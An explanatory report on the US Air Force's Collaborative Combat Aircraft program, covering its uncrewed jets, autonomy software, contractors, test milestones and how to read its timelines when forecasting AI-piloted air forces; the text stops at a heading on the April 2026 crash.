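# Collaborative Combat Aircraft as a measure of how soon AI-piloted air forces could exist

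## What Collaborative Combat Aircraft are and who is building them

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly with its crewed fighters and take direction from the pilots inside them. Software flies the jet, while a human gives it tasks and decides whether it may fire. The Air Force ordered two designs into production in June 2026, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril, and is still choosing the software that will direct the jets in combat. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists many possible jobs for the jets: fighting other aircraft, attacking ground targets, jamming radars and radios, finding targets for others, and gathering intelligence.

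### Why the Air Force wants them

The Air Force wants CCAs largely to save money. Its fleet has been shrinking since the 1990s, partly because crewed aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that buying only F-35 and F-15EX fighters would lead to "an unaffordable Air Force", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He wanted an aircraft at a fraction of an F-35's price. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchasing, said in June 2026 that the two CCA designs had met a goal of one-third the cost of an F-35A, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). An F-35A averages about $83 million in its current production lot, which would put a CCA at roughly $28 million. That figure is an inference, because the Air Force had not disclosed the program's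 costs. Officials also hope to save on upkeep by having people train on CCAs in simulation while the jets stay on the ground.

The other reason is China, whose long-range missiles and air defenses have made it much harder for the United States to count on air superiority, meaning enough control of an area of sky to operate there without crippling interference. More aircraft would give those defenses more targets, and a CCA can carry missiles or a sensor forward without putting a pilot at risk. Kendall suggested thinking of CCAs as remotely controlled versions of the pods and weapons that already hang under a fighter's wings, according to a U.S. Space Force account of the speech. The pilot gets more missiles and sensors, spread over several aircraft, and the Air Force doesn't need another pilot for each one. Kendall added that CCAs would not reduce the planned number of crewed fighters, and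 a 2025 Air Force report to Congress likewise treated them as an addition to the crewed fleet. This matters for anyone using the program to forecast an air force without pilots, because the people running it are not trying to build one.

In May 2026, members of the House Armed Services Committee raised the concern that later CCAs may need enough range and speed to fly from the United States to a war in the Pacific, because Chinese missiles threaten closer bases. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that CCAs would hop from base to base and have the range to do so.

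In his 2023 speech, Kendall also gave a "notional" fleet size of 1,000 CCAs, based on two for each of 200 planned next-generation fighters and two for each of 300 F-35s. He described this as a planning assumption for working out things like training ranges and unit structures, and said outright that it was not an inventory objective. He called the 300 F-35s "somewhat arbitrary". He had earlier talked of up to five CCAs per fighter, and he explained the lower ratio partly by the risk that an overambitious program would run late and over budget. The Air Force still gives about 1,000 as its eventual aim, but the number began as a round guess about fleet structure, and a forecaster should not infer a delivery date from it.

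### One mission, step by step

No CCA has yet gone to war. A plausible mission, assembled from tests and official descriptions, would have an F-22 pilot in charge, because the F-22 is the first fighter that the Air Force will pair with CCAs. It might run like this:

1. Two CCAs take off and fly to a holding area. Nobody steers them.
2. The F-22 pilot orders one of them to patrol a stretch of sky. The order is short, more like an instruction to a junior wingman than a movement of a joystick.
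3. A radar, on the F-22 or somewhere else, picks up an enemy aircraft. A data link passes the track (where the aircraft is and where it is heading) to the CCA.
4. The pilot assigns that target to the CCA.
5. The CCA's software works out how to do the job: what course to take, how high and fast to fly, when the target will be in range.
6. The pilot authorizes the shot. The CCA then runs through the firing sequence and launches the missile.

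F-22 pilots have already sent orders like those in the second and fourth steps to an MQ-20, an older drone that stands in for CCAs in tests (General Atomics, *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*). Real CCAs have shown these abilities only in separate tests. In the first live shot, in July 2026, Anduril's software received the track of a simulated target, an operator told the jet to engage, and the jet fired a real missile. An F-22 pilot first directed a CCA in flight three months later, in a test with simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

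How much pilots will want to supervise between those steps depends partly on habit. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) reports Helfrich's recollection that the first pilots brought into the program wanted every bit of information and control over every minute thing the CCA did, but let go of much of it as they grew comfortable. This is an official's anecdote about their own program, but it fits the design, because a pilot who had to fly one jet and micromanage two others would be worse off than a pilot flying alone.

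### How much the aircraft does for itself

People use "drone" for machines that have little in common. Asking who flies the aircraft and who picks the target helps in judging how close anyone is to an AI pilot.

| Kind of aircraft | Who flies it | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone, such as the MQ-9 Reaper | A human at a ground station, over a data link | A human |
| Aircraft on a fixed autopilot | Software that holds a course a human has set, whatever happens around it | A human |
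| Semi-autonomous aircraft, such as a CCA | Software that also works out how to carry out an assigned task | A human |
| Aircraft that chooses its own targets | Software | Software |

The Air Force uses "semi-autonomous" to describe an aircraft that flies and carries out tasks itself under human direction. The Pentagon also uses the word in a narrower sense, for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by the human's role in selecting and engaging targets, with little regard to how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further human action. It is human-supervised if a human watches and can halt the attack. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only what a human has selected. Commentators routinely use these terms interchangeably,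 a habit that Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls imprecise at best.

CCAs are semi-autonomous in both senses, and officials say they will stay that way. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* promises that only a human operator will decide whether to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical major weapon programs, said the tests had shown that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits the pilot has defined. The two statements are compatible. Still, an aircraft that can receive a target's track, fly the intercept and fire on command already does much of what an aircraft choosing its own targets would have to do. An aircraft choosing its own targets would also need to tell enemies from friends and airliners, which is a hard problem. The only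 other difference is the rule requiring a human decision, which governments can change faster than they can build jets.

### Three things to buy

The Air Force trains pilots to make the decisions in its crewed fighters, but for CCAs it has to buy a substitute for the pilot along with the aircraft. It has divided that substitute into two parts.

Each aircraft comes with flight autonomy, the software that keeps it stable and lets it take off, follow a course and land. Mission autonomy is the software that decides how to carry out a combat task a human has assigned. The Air Force buys it under separate contracts, often from a different company. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the U.S. Air Force's announcement of the June 2026 production orders, describes this as "software sold separately". A government-owned interface standard, the Autonomy Government Reference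 Architecture (A-GRA), is supposed to let any approved company's mission autonomy run on any of the aircraft.

In a February 2026 flight, for example, General Atomics supplied the jet and another company, Collins Aerospace, supplied the mission software, called Sidekick. Military Times (2026) reported that the jet carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours.

The aircraft and their mission autonomy are on separate schedules. In June 2026 the Air Force committed to building the jets, but it plans to name its main supplier of mission autonomy only by summer 2027. Counting finished airframes as AI pilots will therefore give the wrong date for an AI-piloted air force.

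### The companies and the Air Force offices

General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, which built the Predator and Reaper drones, makes the FQ-42A, which it named Dark Merlin and later Vengeance. It based the aircraft on an experimental jet that favored endurance over speed and agility. Anduril, a much younger defense firm, makes the FQ-44A Fury, a design it acquired in 2023 by buying a smaller company, Blue Force Technologies. In these designations, F stands for fighter and Q for uncrewed, and a Y in front marks a prototype, as in YFQ-42A. In 2024 the two companies beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in the competition for Increment 1, the first round of CCA design and purchase.

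Three companies are competing to be the main supplier of mission autonomy for that first round. Collins Aerospace, part of the defense group RTX, offers Sidekick. Shield AI, a software specialist, offers Hivemind. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes a test in which Hivemind flew CCAs in formation. Anduril offers Lattice, so it is selling both a jet and software to replace the pilot. General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are also in the pool of approved software vendors and could win work later.

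Increment 2, the second round, is at the concept stage. Nine companies hold early contracts, but the Air Force has not disclosed their names. As many as six designs could go forward, and the concept work may end by May 2027, according to *Up to six designs could move ahead* (Novelly, 2026).

Helfrich's acquisition office for fighters and advanced aircraft buys CCAs for the government. The 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California, part of Air Force Materiel Command, helps run the flight tests. The Experimental Operations Unit (EOU), a group of operational airmen at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, works out how CCAs will be used in practice. The unit belongs to Air Combat Command, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Beale Air Force Base in California is the preferred location for a unit that would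 keep CCAs ready to deploy at short notice.

### Why forecasters watch this program

There is little good evidence about when an AI-piloted force could exist, meaning units of combat aircraft flown by software, in numbers large enough to affect a war between major powers. A laboratory demonstration can show that software can fly an aircraft in combat, but not how long an air force needs to buy, test and trust it. China paraded several uncrewed combat jets through Beijing in September 2025, but outsiders cannot tell how much their software does. The CCA program offers better evidence because it is large, is run by a major power and puts software in the pilot's role. Its dates are also public, so forecasters can check each promise against what happened.

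The public record is incomplete because the Air Force chooses what to publish, and its announcements focus on successes. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force declined to discuss test plans or desired outcomes before its December 2026 exercise and promised only "limited details" afterwards. The main dates below leave out a crash in the California desert that grounded the YFQ-42A for about a month in the spring of 2026.

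- March 2023: Kendall announces the notional plan for 1,000 CCAs.
- April 2024: the Air Force picks Anduril and General Atomics to build Increment 1 test aircraft.
- 27 August 2025: the YFQ-42A makes its first flight.
- 31 October 2025: the YFQ-44A makes its first flight, semi-autonomously, as Anduril was keen to stress in Losey (2025), in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*.
- 17 June 2026: the Air Force announces production contracts for both aircraft, with a goal of more than 150 by the end of the decade.
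- July 2026: a YFQ-44A fires the program's first live missile.
- October 2026: an F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A in flight.
- December 2026: both types, each with a missile shot behind it, are due to fly in Emerald Flag, an exercise meant to help bring CCAs into the Air Force's inventory.

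## Choosing the start date and the finish line

General Atomics flew the first CCA, the YFQ-42A, 16 months after the Air Force picked the company to build one. That flight came six and a half years after the Air Force first flew a cheap jet meant to accompany fighters, and more than 23 years after Boeing first flew an uncrewed jet built for combat. These three intervals lead to very different forecasts, so anyone who uses CCA to judge how long an AI-piloted force takes to build first has to choose a start date and a finish line. That choice changes the answer by years, whereas the YFQ-42A crash in the spring of 2026 stopped that aircraft's test flights for only weeks.

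### What the Air Force had already built

The earliest reasonable start date comes from a failed program. In the early 2000s the Air Force and the Navy each had a project under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to build an uncrewed combat jet. Boeing's X-45A, for the Air Force, first flew on 22 May 2002, and Northrop Grumman's X-47A, for the Navy, followed on 23 February 2003. In 2003 the Pentagon merged the projects into one program, Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS), and both companies planned larger successors. The range requirement for Boeing's successor, the X-45C, assumed that the jet would fly to a target chosen in advance, strike it and return. In one way this was more ambitious than CCA, because the jet didn't depend on a crewed fighter nearby. Planners also considered having the officer in the back seat of an F-15E direct several of the jets, which is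 close to the CCA idea.

The test flights went well enough that in November 2005 the Pentagon scheduled a fly-off between the two companies' demonstrators. Three months later it broke up the program. The recorded causes have more to do with management and money than with the aircraft. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had expected problems. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), the original goals were manageable, but the Pentagon cut three years from the development schedule and the Air Force then asked for longer range and the ability to attack enemy electronics. Congress cut the Air Force's funding for the program by almost half in fiscal 2005, as GAO later recorded, and the Pentagon took control of the money away from DARPA. The program's management and goals had changed several times, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft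 Systems* (2006). In February 2006 a Pentagon-wide defense review gave what remained of the program to the Navy to develop a jet that could fly from aircraft carriers, and the Air Force turned to planning a new bomber.

J-UCAS would have been slow even if it had survived. A U.S. Department of Defense budget document put the decision on developing an operational aircraft at around 2012, ten years after the X-45A first flew. The Air Force ordered CCAs into production less than ten months after the first one flew.

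Official targets from that period were a poor guide. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the Pentagon's deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010. In its 2006 review, the Pentagon went further and aimed for about 45 percent of its future long-range strike force to be uncrewed, according to Weatherington (2006), in *Unmanned Combat Air Systems*, a Pentagon briefing. The Pentagon also ended its main joint program for uncrewed combat jets in the same review.

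CCA inherited little hardware from this earlier work. Boeing and Northrop Grumman, which had built the demonstrators, both lost the first CCA competition. GAO noted in following up its 2006 audit that the Air Force had continued some related laboratory research, such as work on refueling uncrewed aircraft in flight. The closest thing to an inheritance is the common operating system that J-UCAS was supposed to have for both companies' jets, much as A-GRA is supposed to let one company's mission autonomy run on another's aircraft.

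A second candidate is 5 March 2019, when the XQ-58A Valkyrie first flew in Arizona. Kratos, a drone maker, built it for an Air Force Research Laboratory project on whether better design tools and commercial manufacturing could make combat drones faster and cheaper to build. The jet flew about two and a half years after Kratos got the contract, and its estimated price at 50 a year was about $4 million each, a small fraction of the price of a CCA. In March 2021, on its sixth flight, it opened its weapons bay and released a small drone. The Air Force then decided that the XQ-58A was too small for CCA, but the case for buying cheap jets in quantity carried over.

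The Air Force's Skyborg program offers a third date, 23 July 2020, when the service gave contracts to Kratos, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman to compete to supply an uncrewed wingman cheap enough to risk losing. It dropped Northrop Grumman that December. In flight tests in 2021, the Air Force ran the same autonomy software on aircraft from different makers, an early version of what it now wants from A-GRA. No Skyborg fleet followed, and the Air Force pursued the wingman idea through CCA instead. Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman later won first-round CCA contracts. Blue Force Technologies, Fury's original developer, had held a contract for Skyborg experiments.

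The closest relative of a CCA is the XQ-67A, which General Atomics first flew on 28 February 2024. It came out of the Off-Board Sensing Station program, which aimed to develop an uncrewed jet that would fly ahead of crewed aircraft and send back sensor data. The Air Force Research Laboratory also wanted to test building aircraft around a common core, like the chassis of a car, so that a company could produce new versions without starting over. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Atomics based its CCA entry on the XQ-67A, and the Air Force picked that entry eight weeks after the XQ-67A's first flight.

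Anduril also started with an existing design. Fury began as a drone intended to play the enemy in pilot training (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay*).

### When the CCA program itself began

Contract work started before the obvious date of 24 April 2024, when the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft. Those awards were options on contracts that the companies already held. *GA-ASI Selected to Build CCA for AFLCMC* (2024) mentions an initial six-month phase that ended with a successful review of the preliminary design, so General Atomics must have started by late October 2023. The Congressional Research Service dates the first CCA contracts to January 2024, which looks too late, at least for General Atomics. *US Air Force readies to award collaborative combat aircraft deals* (Losey, 2024) confirms that all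 five original competitors were under contract by mid-February.

The Air Force has used more than one start date. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* reports that the first flight came "in less than two years from program launch", which fits a launch in the autumn of 2023. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*, Kendall said in April 2024 that the service had announced its intent to pursue CCAs just over two years earlier. The first flight came about three and a half years after that announcement.

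### Six finish lines

People who say that CCAs have "arrived" could mean any of several milestones. The table lists these roughly in order of how useful they would be to a forecaster, with the evidence that would show whether each has been reached.

| Finish line | Evidence that the program has reached it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | A prototype takes off and lands | Reached in August 2025 (YFQ-42A) and October 2025 (YFQ-44A) |
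| First missile shot | The jet launches a live missile on an operator's order | Reached in July 2026 (YFQ-44A) and November 2026 (YFQ-42A) |
| Production decision | The Air Force signs contracts for aircraft meant for operational use | Reached on 17 June 2026 |
| First operational unit | The Air Force declares initial operational capability for a unit that has its own jets, mission autonomy, weapons and maintainers | Not reached |
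| 150 aircraft | The Air Force accepts delivery of the 150th jet, with working mission autonomy | Not reached; the goal is the end of the decade |
| A force able to fight without crewed fighters | In repeated, demanding exercises, CCAs find, identify and attack targets with no crewed fighter in the air | Not reached; the Air Force has no plan for it |

The Air Force ordered the FQ-44A and the FQ-42A into production before each had fired its first missile, the reverse of the order one would expect. The FQ-44A's first shot came 23 days after its production order, going by the date on the photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). The FQ-42A's came in November, about five months after its order, according to D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). A production order shows what a government is willing to pay for, but it is only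 indirect evidence of what the aircraft can do.

The June contracts also cover "engineering and manufacturing development", the phase in which a company finishes a design and gets it ready for the factory, so some development work remained when the Air Force made its production decision. Starting production before development is finished can cause delays. Production of a larger version of the Global Hawk, an uncrewed spy plane, began in July 2004, before the design had settled. GAO found that within a year there were more than 2,000 authorized changes to a set of 1,400 engineering drawings, and the planned start of operational testing slipped by two years. The CCA designs were in better shape, since both had been flying for months and the Air Force had invited all five original bidders to compete again before it chose, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General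 Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Still, a forecaster should count the production decision as the start of more work.

An operational unit has to be ready to take CCAs to war. The Experimental Operations Unit, which the U.S. Air Force says finished an exercise with CCAs at Edwards Air Force Base in April 2026, is a different kind of unit because its job is to learn how to use the jets. The planned unit at Beale would be a better candidate, though in May 2025 the Air Force had only named Beale as its preferred location.

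Sources describe the 150-aircraft line differently. The U.S. Air Force says it will "procure" more than 150 by the end of the decade, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says the companies will build them by then. The Air Force could order a jet in 2029 and receive it a year or more later, so the count should be based on deliveries. At the planning ratio of two CCAs per fighter, 150 would be enough to accompany 75 fighters. Jets without mission autonomy shouldn't count toward an AI-piloted force.

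To reach the last line, CCAs would have to fight without the judgment, and often the sensors, of a pilot nearby, though an operator on the ground could still authorize each shot. The Air Force describes CCAs as potentially able to fly alone or in small groups, but fighting alone is much harder, and the first 150 aircraft were never meant to do it. In February 2024 Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, called the autonomy software the hardest part of the program. Losey reported that Hunter was confident of getting useful autonomy into Increment 1 but expected it to be more limited than what would come later.

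### The same events on five clocks

The next table gives the time from each start date to each of the three finish lines the program has reached, rounded to the nearest month. Each column uses the first CCA to reach that finish line.

| Start date | First flight | Production decision | First missile shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-UCAS ends, February 2006 | 234 | 244 | 245 |
| XQ-58A first flies, 5 March 2019 | 78 | 87 | 88 |
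| First Skyborg contracts, 23 July 2020 | 61 | 71 | 72 |
| XQ-67A first flies, 28 February 2024 | 18 | 28 | 28 |
| Air Force picks two CCA builders, 24 April 2024 | 16 | 26 | 27 |

General Atomics says it took 15 months to go from award to first flight, according to GovConWire, a trade publication. The Air Force and the company announced the flight on 27 August 2025, just over 16 months after the award, but TWZ's *YFQ-42 ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown For The First Time* noted that they did not make clear when it had happened. The difference is probably rounding, since a flight before 24 August would have come less than 16 full months after the award.

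The first-to-finish figures don't show that the jet that flew first was the second to fire a missile. The YFQ-42A flew 16 months after the award and fired a missile after about 31. The YFQ-44A took 18 months to fly but only about 27 to fire. The crash that grounded the YFQ-42A may explain part of this, and General Atomics also had the extra work of launching from an internal weapons bay, which the YFQ-44A doesn't have.

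The most common mistake in timing programs like this is to start at the contract, which leaves out the work done before it. According to GovConWire, Anduril said the FQ-44A went from a prototype contract to a production contract faster than any other fighter in over 50 years. That may well be true, but when the Air Force awarded the prototype contracts, General Atomics had just flown an aircraft closely related to its entry, Anduril owned a design that another company had started, and the Air Force had spent years testing cheap jets and the software to fly them. The 26 months cover only the time from that point to a production order. A country without this earlier work should expect to take much longer.

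Starting too early is also misleading. The 244 months since J-UCAS ended include about ten years in which the Air Force continued some related research but was not trying to buy an uncrewed fighter. A long gap like this is some evidence of how governments change their minds, which a forecaster should allow for, but very little evidence of how hard the engineering is.

The best start date is when the US program was at the stage that the program being forecast has reached now. For Increment 2, or for another air force that has already flown a close prototype and has companies ready to build, counting from April 2024 is reasonable. For a country with capable drone makers but no jet of this type, the XQ-58A's first flight is a better start date, although it leaves out the two and a half years Kratos took to reach that flight. Counted from then, the production decision took more than seven years.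 These timelines are rough guides because they rest on one case, and a country that copies what the United States has learned could move faster.

The other common error is to treat an aircraft's first flight as its fielding, when the two can be years apart. The XQ-58A made its sixth flight two years after its first, and the Marine Corps did not choose Kratos and Northrop Grumman to turn it into an operational aircraft until January 2026, almost seven years after the first flight. The X-45A, X-47A and XQ-67A also flew, but none entered service.

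CCA has moved much faster than its predecessors, but the same caution applies. If the Air Force takes delivery of its 150th jet at the end of 2029, that would be 68 months after the April 2024 award. The first flight, at 16 months, would have come less than a quarter of the way through. On the XQ-58A's timeline, 150 aircraft would have taken almost 11 years.

### The promises of April 2024

When the Air Force picked its two builders, it said it was on track for a production decision in fiscal 2026 and would "field a fully operational capability before the end of the decade".

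The Air Force kept its first promise. The decision came on 17 June, in the ninth month of fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026. The Air Force called this four months ahead of schedule, which is about right if the deadline was the last day of the fiscal year. The promise covered the whole year, though, so "on time" is fairer. That is still a good result for a Pentagon aircraft program. The program may have cost more than planned. In June 2024, two months after the awards, the Air Force reportedly asked Congress to move another $150 million to CCA, citing higher costs than it had expected.

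The second promise is still open, and harder to check. "Fully operational capability" doesn't specify a unit or a number of aircraft, and "the end of the decade" could mean 2029 or 2030. The planned numbers have also grown. In 2024 Kendall told Congress to expect orders for more than 100 CCAs within five years. By March 2026 officials were reconsidering a plan for 100 by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. In June the goal became more than 150 by the end of the decade. *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in September Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, announced that the service intends to have at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. Rogoway describes the same goal as buying at least 500 Increment 1 CCAs by then, and those aircraft could again enter service a year or more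 after they are bought.

These larger targets show that the Air Force wants more of the aircraft after seeing them fly, which makes the program somewhat less likely to be cancelled as J-UCAS was. But they are weak evidence about when the aircraft will arrive, as the plans for uncrewed strike forces in 2001 and 2006 showed. The promised production decision was also easier to deliver than an operational capability, because the Air Force could sign contracts once it was satisfied with the prototypes. An operational capability needs working mission autonomy, and the winning supplier has until summer 2027 to meet the Air Force's criteria for initial operations. That deadline is a little over three years after the April 2024 awards and about two and a half years before the end of 2029.

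## Getting an aircraft from contract to missile shot

General Atomics and Anduril each went from a prototype contract to a missile shot in less than three years. Both saved a lot of time by starting with existing designs. Their best-known setbacks were with software.

| Step | FQ-42A (General Atomics) | FQ-44A (Anduril) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | XQ-67A, which first flew in February 2024 | Fury, a training drone that had not yet flown |
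| Prototype contract | April 2024 | April 2024 |
| Start of ground tests | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| First flight | August 2025, by remote control | 31 October 2025, with software in control |
| First flights with an inert missile | 2026, month not published | By February 2026 |
| Best-known setback | Crash on 6 April 2026 | Late first flight |
| Production contract | 17 June 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| First missile shot | November 2026, from an internal bay | July 2026, from under a wing |

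### Starting with an existing design

General Atomics had the bigger head start because the XQ-67A had already flown as a prototype for its CCA, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). Rogoway (2026) explains in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the YFQ-42A is a variation on a design the company calls Gambit 2. General Atomics still had to develop a new autopilot for it, and that autopilot later caused the crash.

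Anduril's design, Fury, came from Blue Force Technologies, which worked on it in 2019 and 2020 with its own money and small contracts from AFWERX, the Air Force's technology incubator, according to TWZ's *The Rise Of Fury*. The design passed its critical design review, the formal check that a design is complete enough to build, and the company tested the engine installation in a wind tunnel. In 2023 the Air Force cancelled its requirement for a drone to play the enemy in training, and dropped Fury. That September, Anduril announced that it had bought Blue Force, as Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies* reported. Seven months later the Air Force chose Fury again, this time as a CCA.

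Losey reported Anduril's claim that it went from a clean-sheet design to flight testing in 556 days. Counting back from 31 October 2025 gives 23 April 2024, the day before the Air Force announced the award. Fury had already passed a critical design review by then, so the design wasn't a clean sheet, though Anduril may well have redrawn much of it for its new job. General Wilsbach's boast in February 2026 that the program went "from concept to prototype in 16 months" has the same problem.

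### Other choices that saved time

Leaving out the cockpit removed a lot of work because the companies didn't have to design or test an ejection seat, an oxygen supply or a pilot's displays. The Air Force could also accept a higher chance of a crash in testing because no pilot's life was at risk. But a test pilot notices when an aircraft is behaving oddly and corrects for it. The companies had to put more of that skill into software, and both had trouble doing so.

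The Air Force also skipped the demonstrator stage. Many programs build a demonstrator to prove an idea and then design a different aircraft for production, as Boeing planned to do with the X-45A and the larger X-45C. In April 2024 the U.S. Air Force instead paid for "production representative test articles", prototypes close to what the factory would later build, although the XQ-67A had already served as a demonstrator for General Atomics. Anduril says it used its full-rate production tooling and methods on the prototypes to find factory problems early. In June 2026 Colonel Helfrich said the production jets would be "at the core" the same designs the Air Force had picked in 2024, with refinements based on testing, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026).

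This approach carried a risk, because if testing had found a serious flaw in either airframe, the company would have had to change its tooling as well as its jet. So far the known faults have been in software, which is much easier to change.

An Anduril spokesperson told Janes (2025) that the company's speed also came from an intense focus on the schedule, a simple aircraft, and close work with the Air Force, which had access to Anduril's computer design files. That access presumably let government engineers follow design changes without waiting for formal documents.

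The last choice was to pay two builders. General Atomics and Anduril knew that the Air Force might drop either of them at the production stage, and that the three companies that lost in 2024 could bid again. It is hard to say how many months this pressure saved. The value of a second aircraft is easier to see, because the YFQ-44A kept flying when the YFQ-42A stopped in April 2026.

### Two approaches to a first flight

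When General Atomics first flew the YFQ-42A in August 2025, a human controlled it from the ground. Company spokesman C. Mark Brinkley said in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025) that General Atomics does this with all its new aircraft because it gets better data and takes less risk. This makes sense because engineers don't yet know exactly how a new airframe will handle, and if new software is also flying it, they may struggle to tell which one caused a problem.

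Anduril decided that software would control the YFQ-44A on every flight, including the first. Before the aircraft flew, Anduril vice president Diem Salmon said it could already taxi to a set of chosen points and back after someone pressed a button. "There is no stick and throttle," Salmon said. On the first flight, software was to fly a preplanned route from takeoff to landing while people on the ground supervised.

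Anduril's push for semi-autonomous software delayed its jet's first flight. In September 2025 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink predicted that the jet would fly in mid-October. It flew on 31 October, about two weeks after he predicted and 65 days after the announcement of the YFQ-42A's first flight. Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026) attributes "a months-long delay" to the software push. Anduril's officials acknowledged at the time that the software had taken longer to get right, but said they would make up the time by doing later tests faster.

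By February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A was flying with an inert missile. That same month, General Atomics completed the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission, according to UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*, about six months after the jet first flew. Anduril then fired a missile roughly four months before General Atomics did.

But General Atomics lost 45 days of flying to the crash, which accounts for part of that lead, and its more difficult launch could account for the rest. General Atomics also said in July, after the crash, that its missile shot was still on schedule, so it may have planned all along to fire later than Anduril. With one aircraft on each side of the comparison, a forecaster can conclude only that flying with software from the start did Anduril no lasting harm.

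The first flight also achieved less than the word "semi-autonomous" suggests. Following a preplanned route requires only flight autonomy, not decisions about how to fight. The Air Force released little about what the jet did or how long it flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*.

### From carrying a missile to firing one

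Both aircraft fired the AIM-120, the US military's standard radar-guided missile for hitting aircraft at long range. The missile flies toward the target's predicted position, receiving corrections over a data link, then switches on its own small radar for the last part of the flight.

The Air Force worked up to the launches in stages. It began with captive carry, in which the jet flies with an inert missile that stays attached. Engineers use these flights to check that the jet can take the load and still handle properly, and that a missile should separate from it safely. The YFQ-44A had started these flights by February 2026, and the Air Force expected the YFQ-42A to follow "in the very near future", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. After captive carry and before the jets fired, engineers tested the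 data link between the jet and the missile. According to the U.S. Air Force, an operator sent commands, and engineers checked in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried them out exactly.

Anduril made the first missile shot in July, when its YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base and launched a missile from under a wing. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Since the missile flew, "inert" presumably means it had a working motor but no explosive warhead. The launch was real, but calling the test a "live" shot, as is common, could mislead people about the missile.

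General Atomics fired its missile in November over the Navy's China Lake range in California. Its test was harder because the missile was launched from an internal bay and had to clear the doors and the disturbed air around them. Carrying weapons inside makes a jet harder for radar to detect. Rogoway argues that this could decide whether a CCA survives at the front of a fight, where the Air Force intends to send it. The FQ-42A can also carry weapons under its wings when avoiding radar detection matters less.

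Both jets fired at simulated aircraft that existed only as data. General Wilsbach said after the July shot that the missile "was tracking the target", but declined to give details. A missile can steer toward a simulated aircraft if something keeps sending it the aircraft's position, but its own radar has nothing to find at the end of its flight, so neither test could show that the missile would have hit a real aircraft.

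The tests showed that a CCA can carry an AIM-120, take an order to fire and release the missile cleanly. The more important gap is that they didn't show whether a CCA, even with help from other aircraft, can track a real opponent well enough to shoot it down. The AIM-120 has hit plenty of aircraft after launches from crewed fighters, and it should do just as well with good data from a CCA. But in a real fight that data would have to come from sensors following an enemy who is turning hard and jamming radars, whereas a simulated target can supply a perfect track every time.

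Two other countries had already gone further in this respect. On 8 December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a Boeing drone similar to a CCA, fired an AIM-120 and destroyed a jet-powered target drone (Defense-Aerospace, *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*, 2025). Earlier that month, a Turkish Kizilelma drone had launched two missiles, one of them at a physical target (Trevithick, *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, 2026). The Air Force could surely arrange the same test, so the United States isn't seriously behind. But a successful missile shot is weak evidence that a country is close to having an AI-piloted force, since Australia and Turkey both managed one before the United States did and neither has such a force.

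### The crash of 6 April 2026

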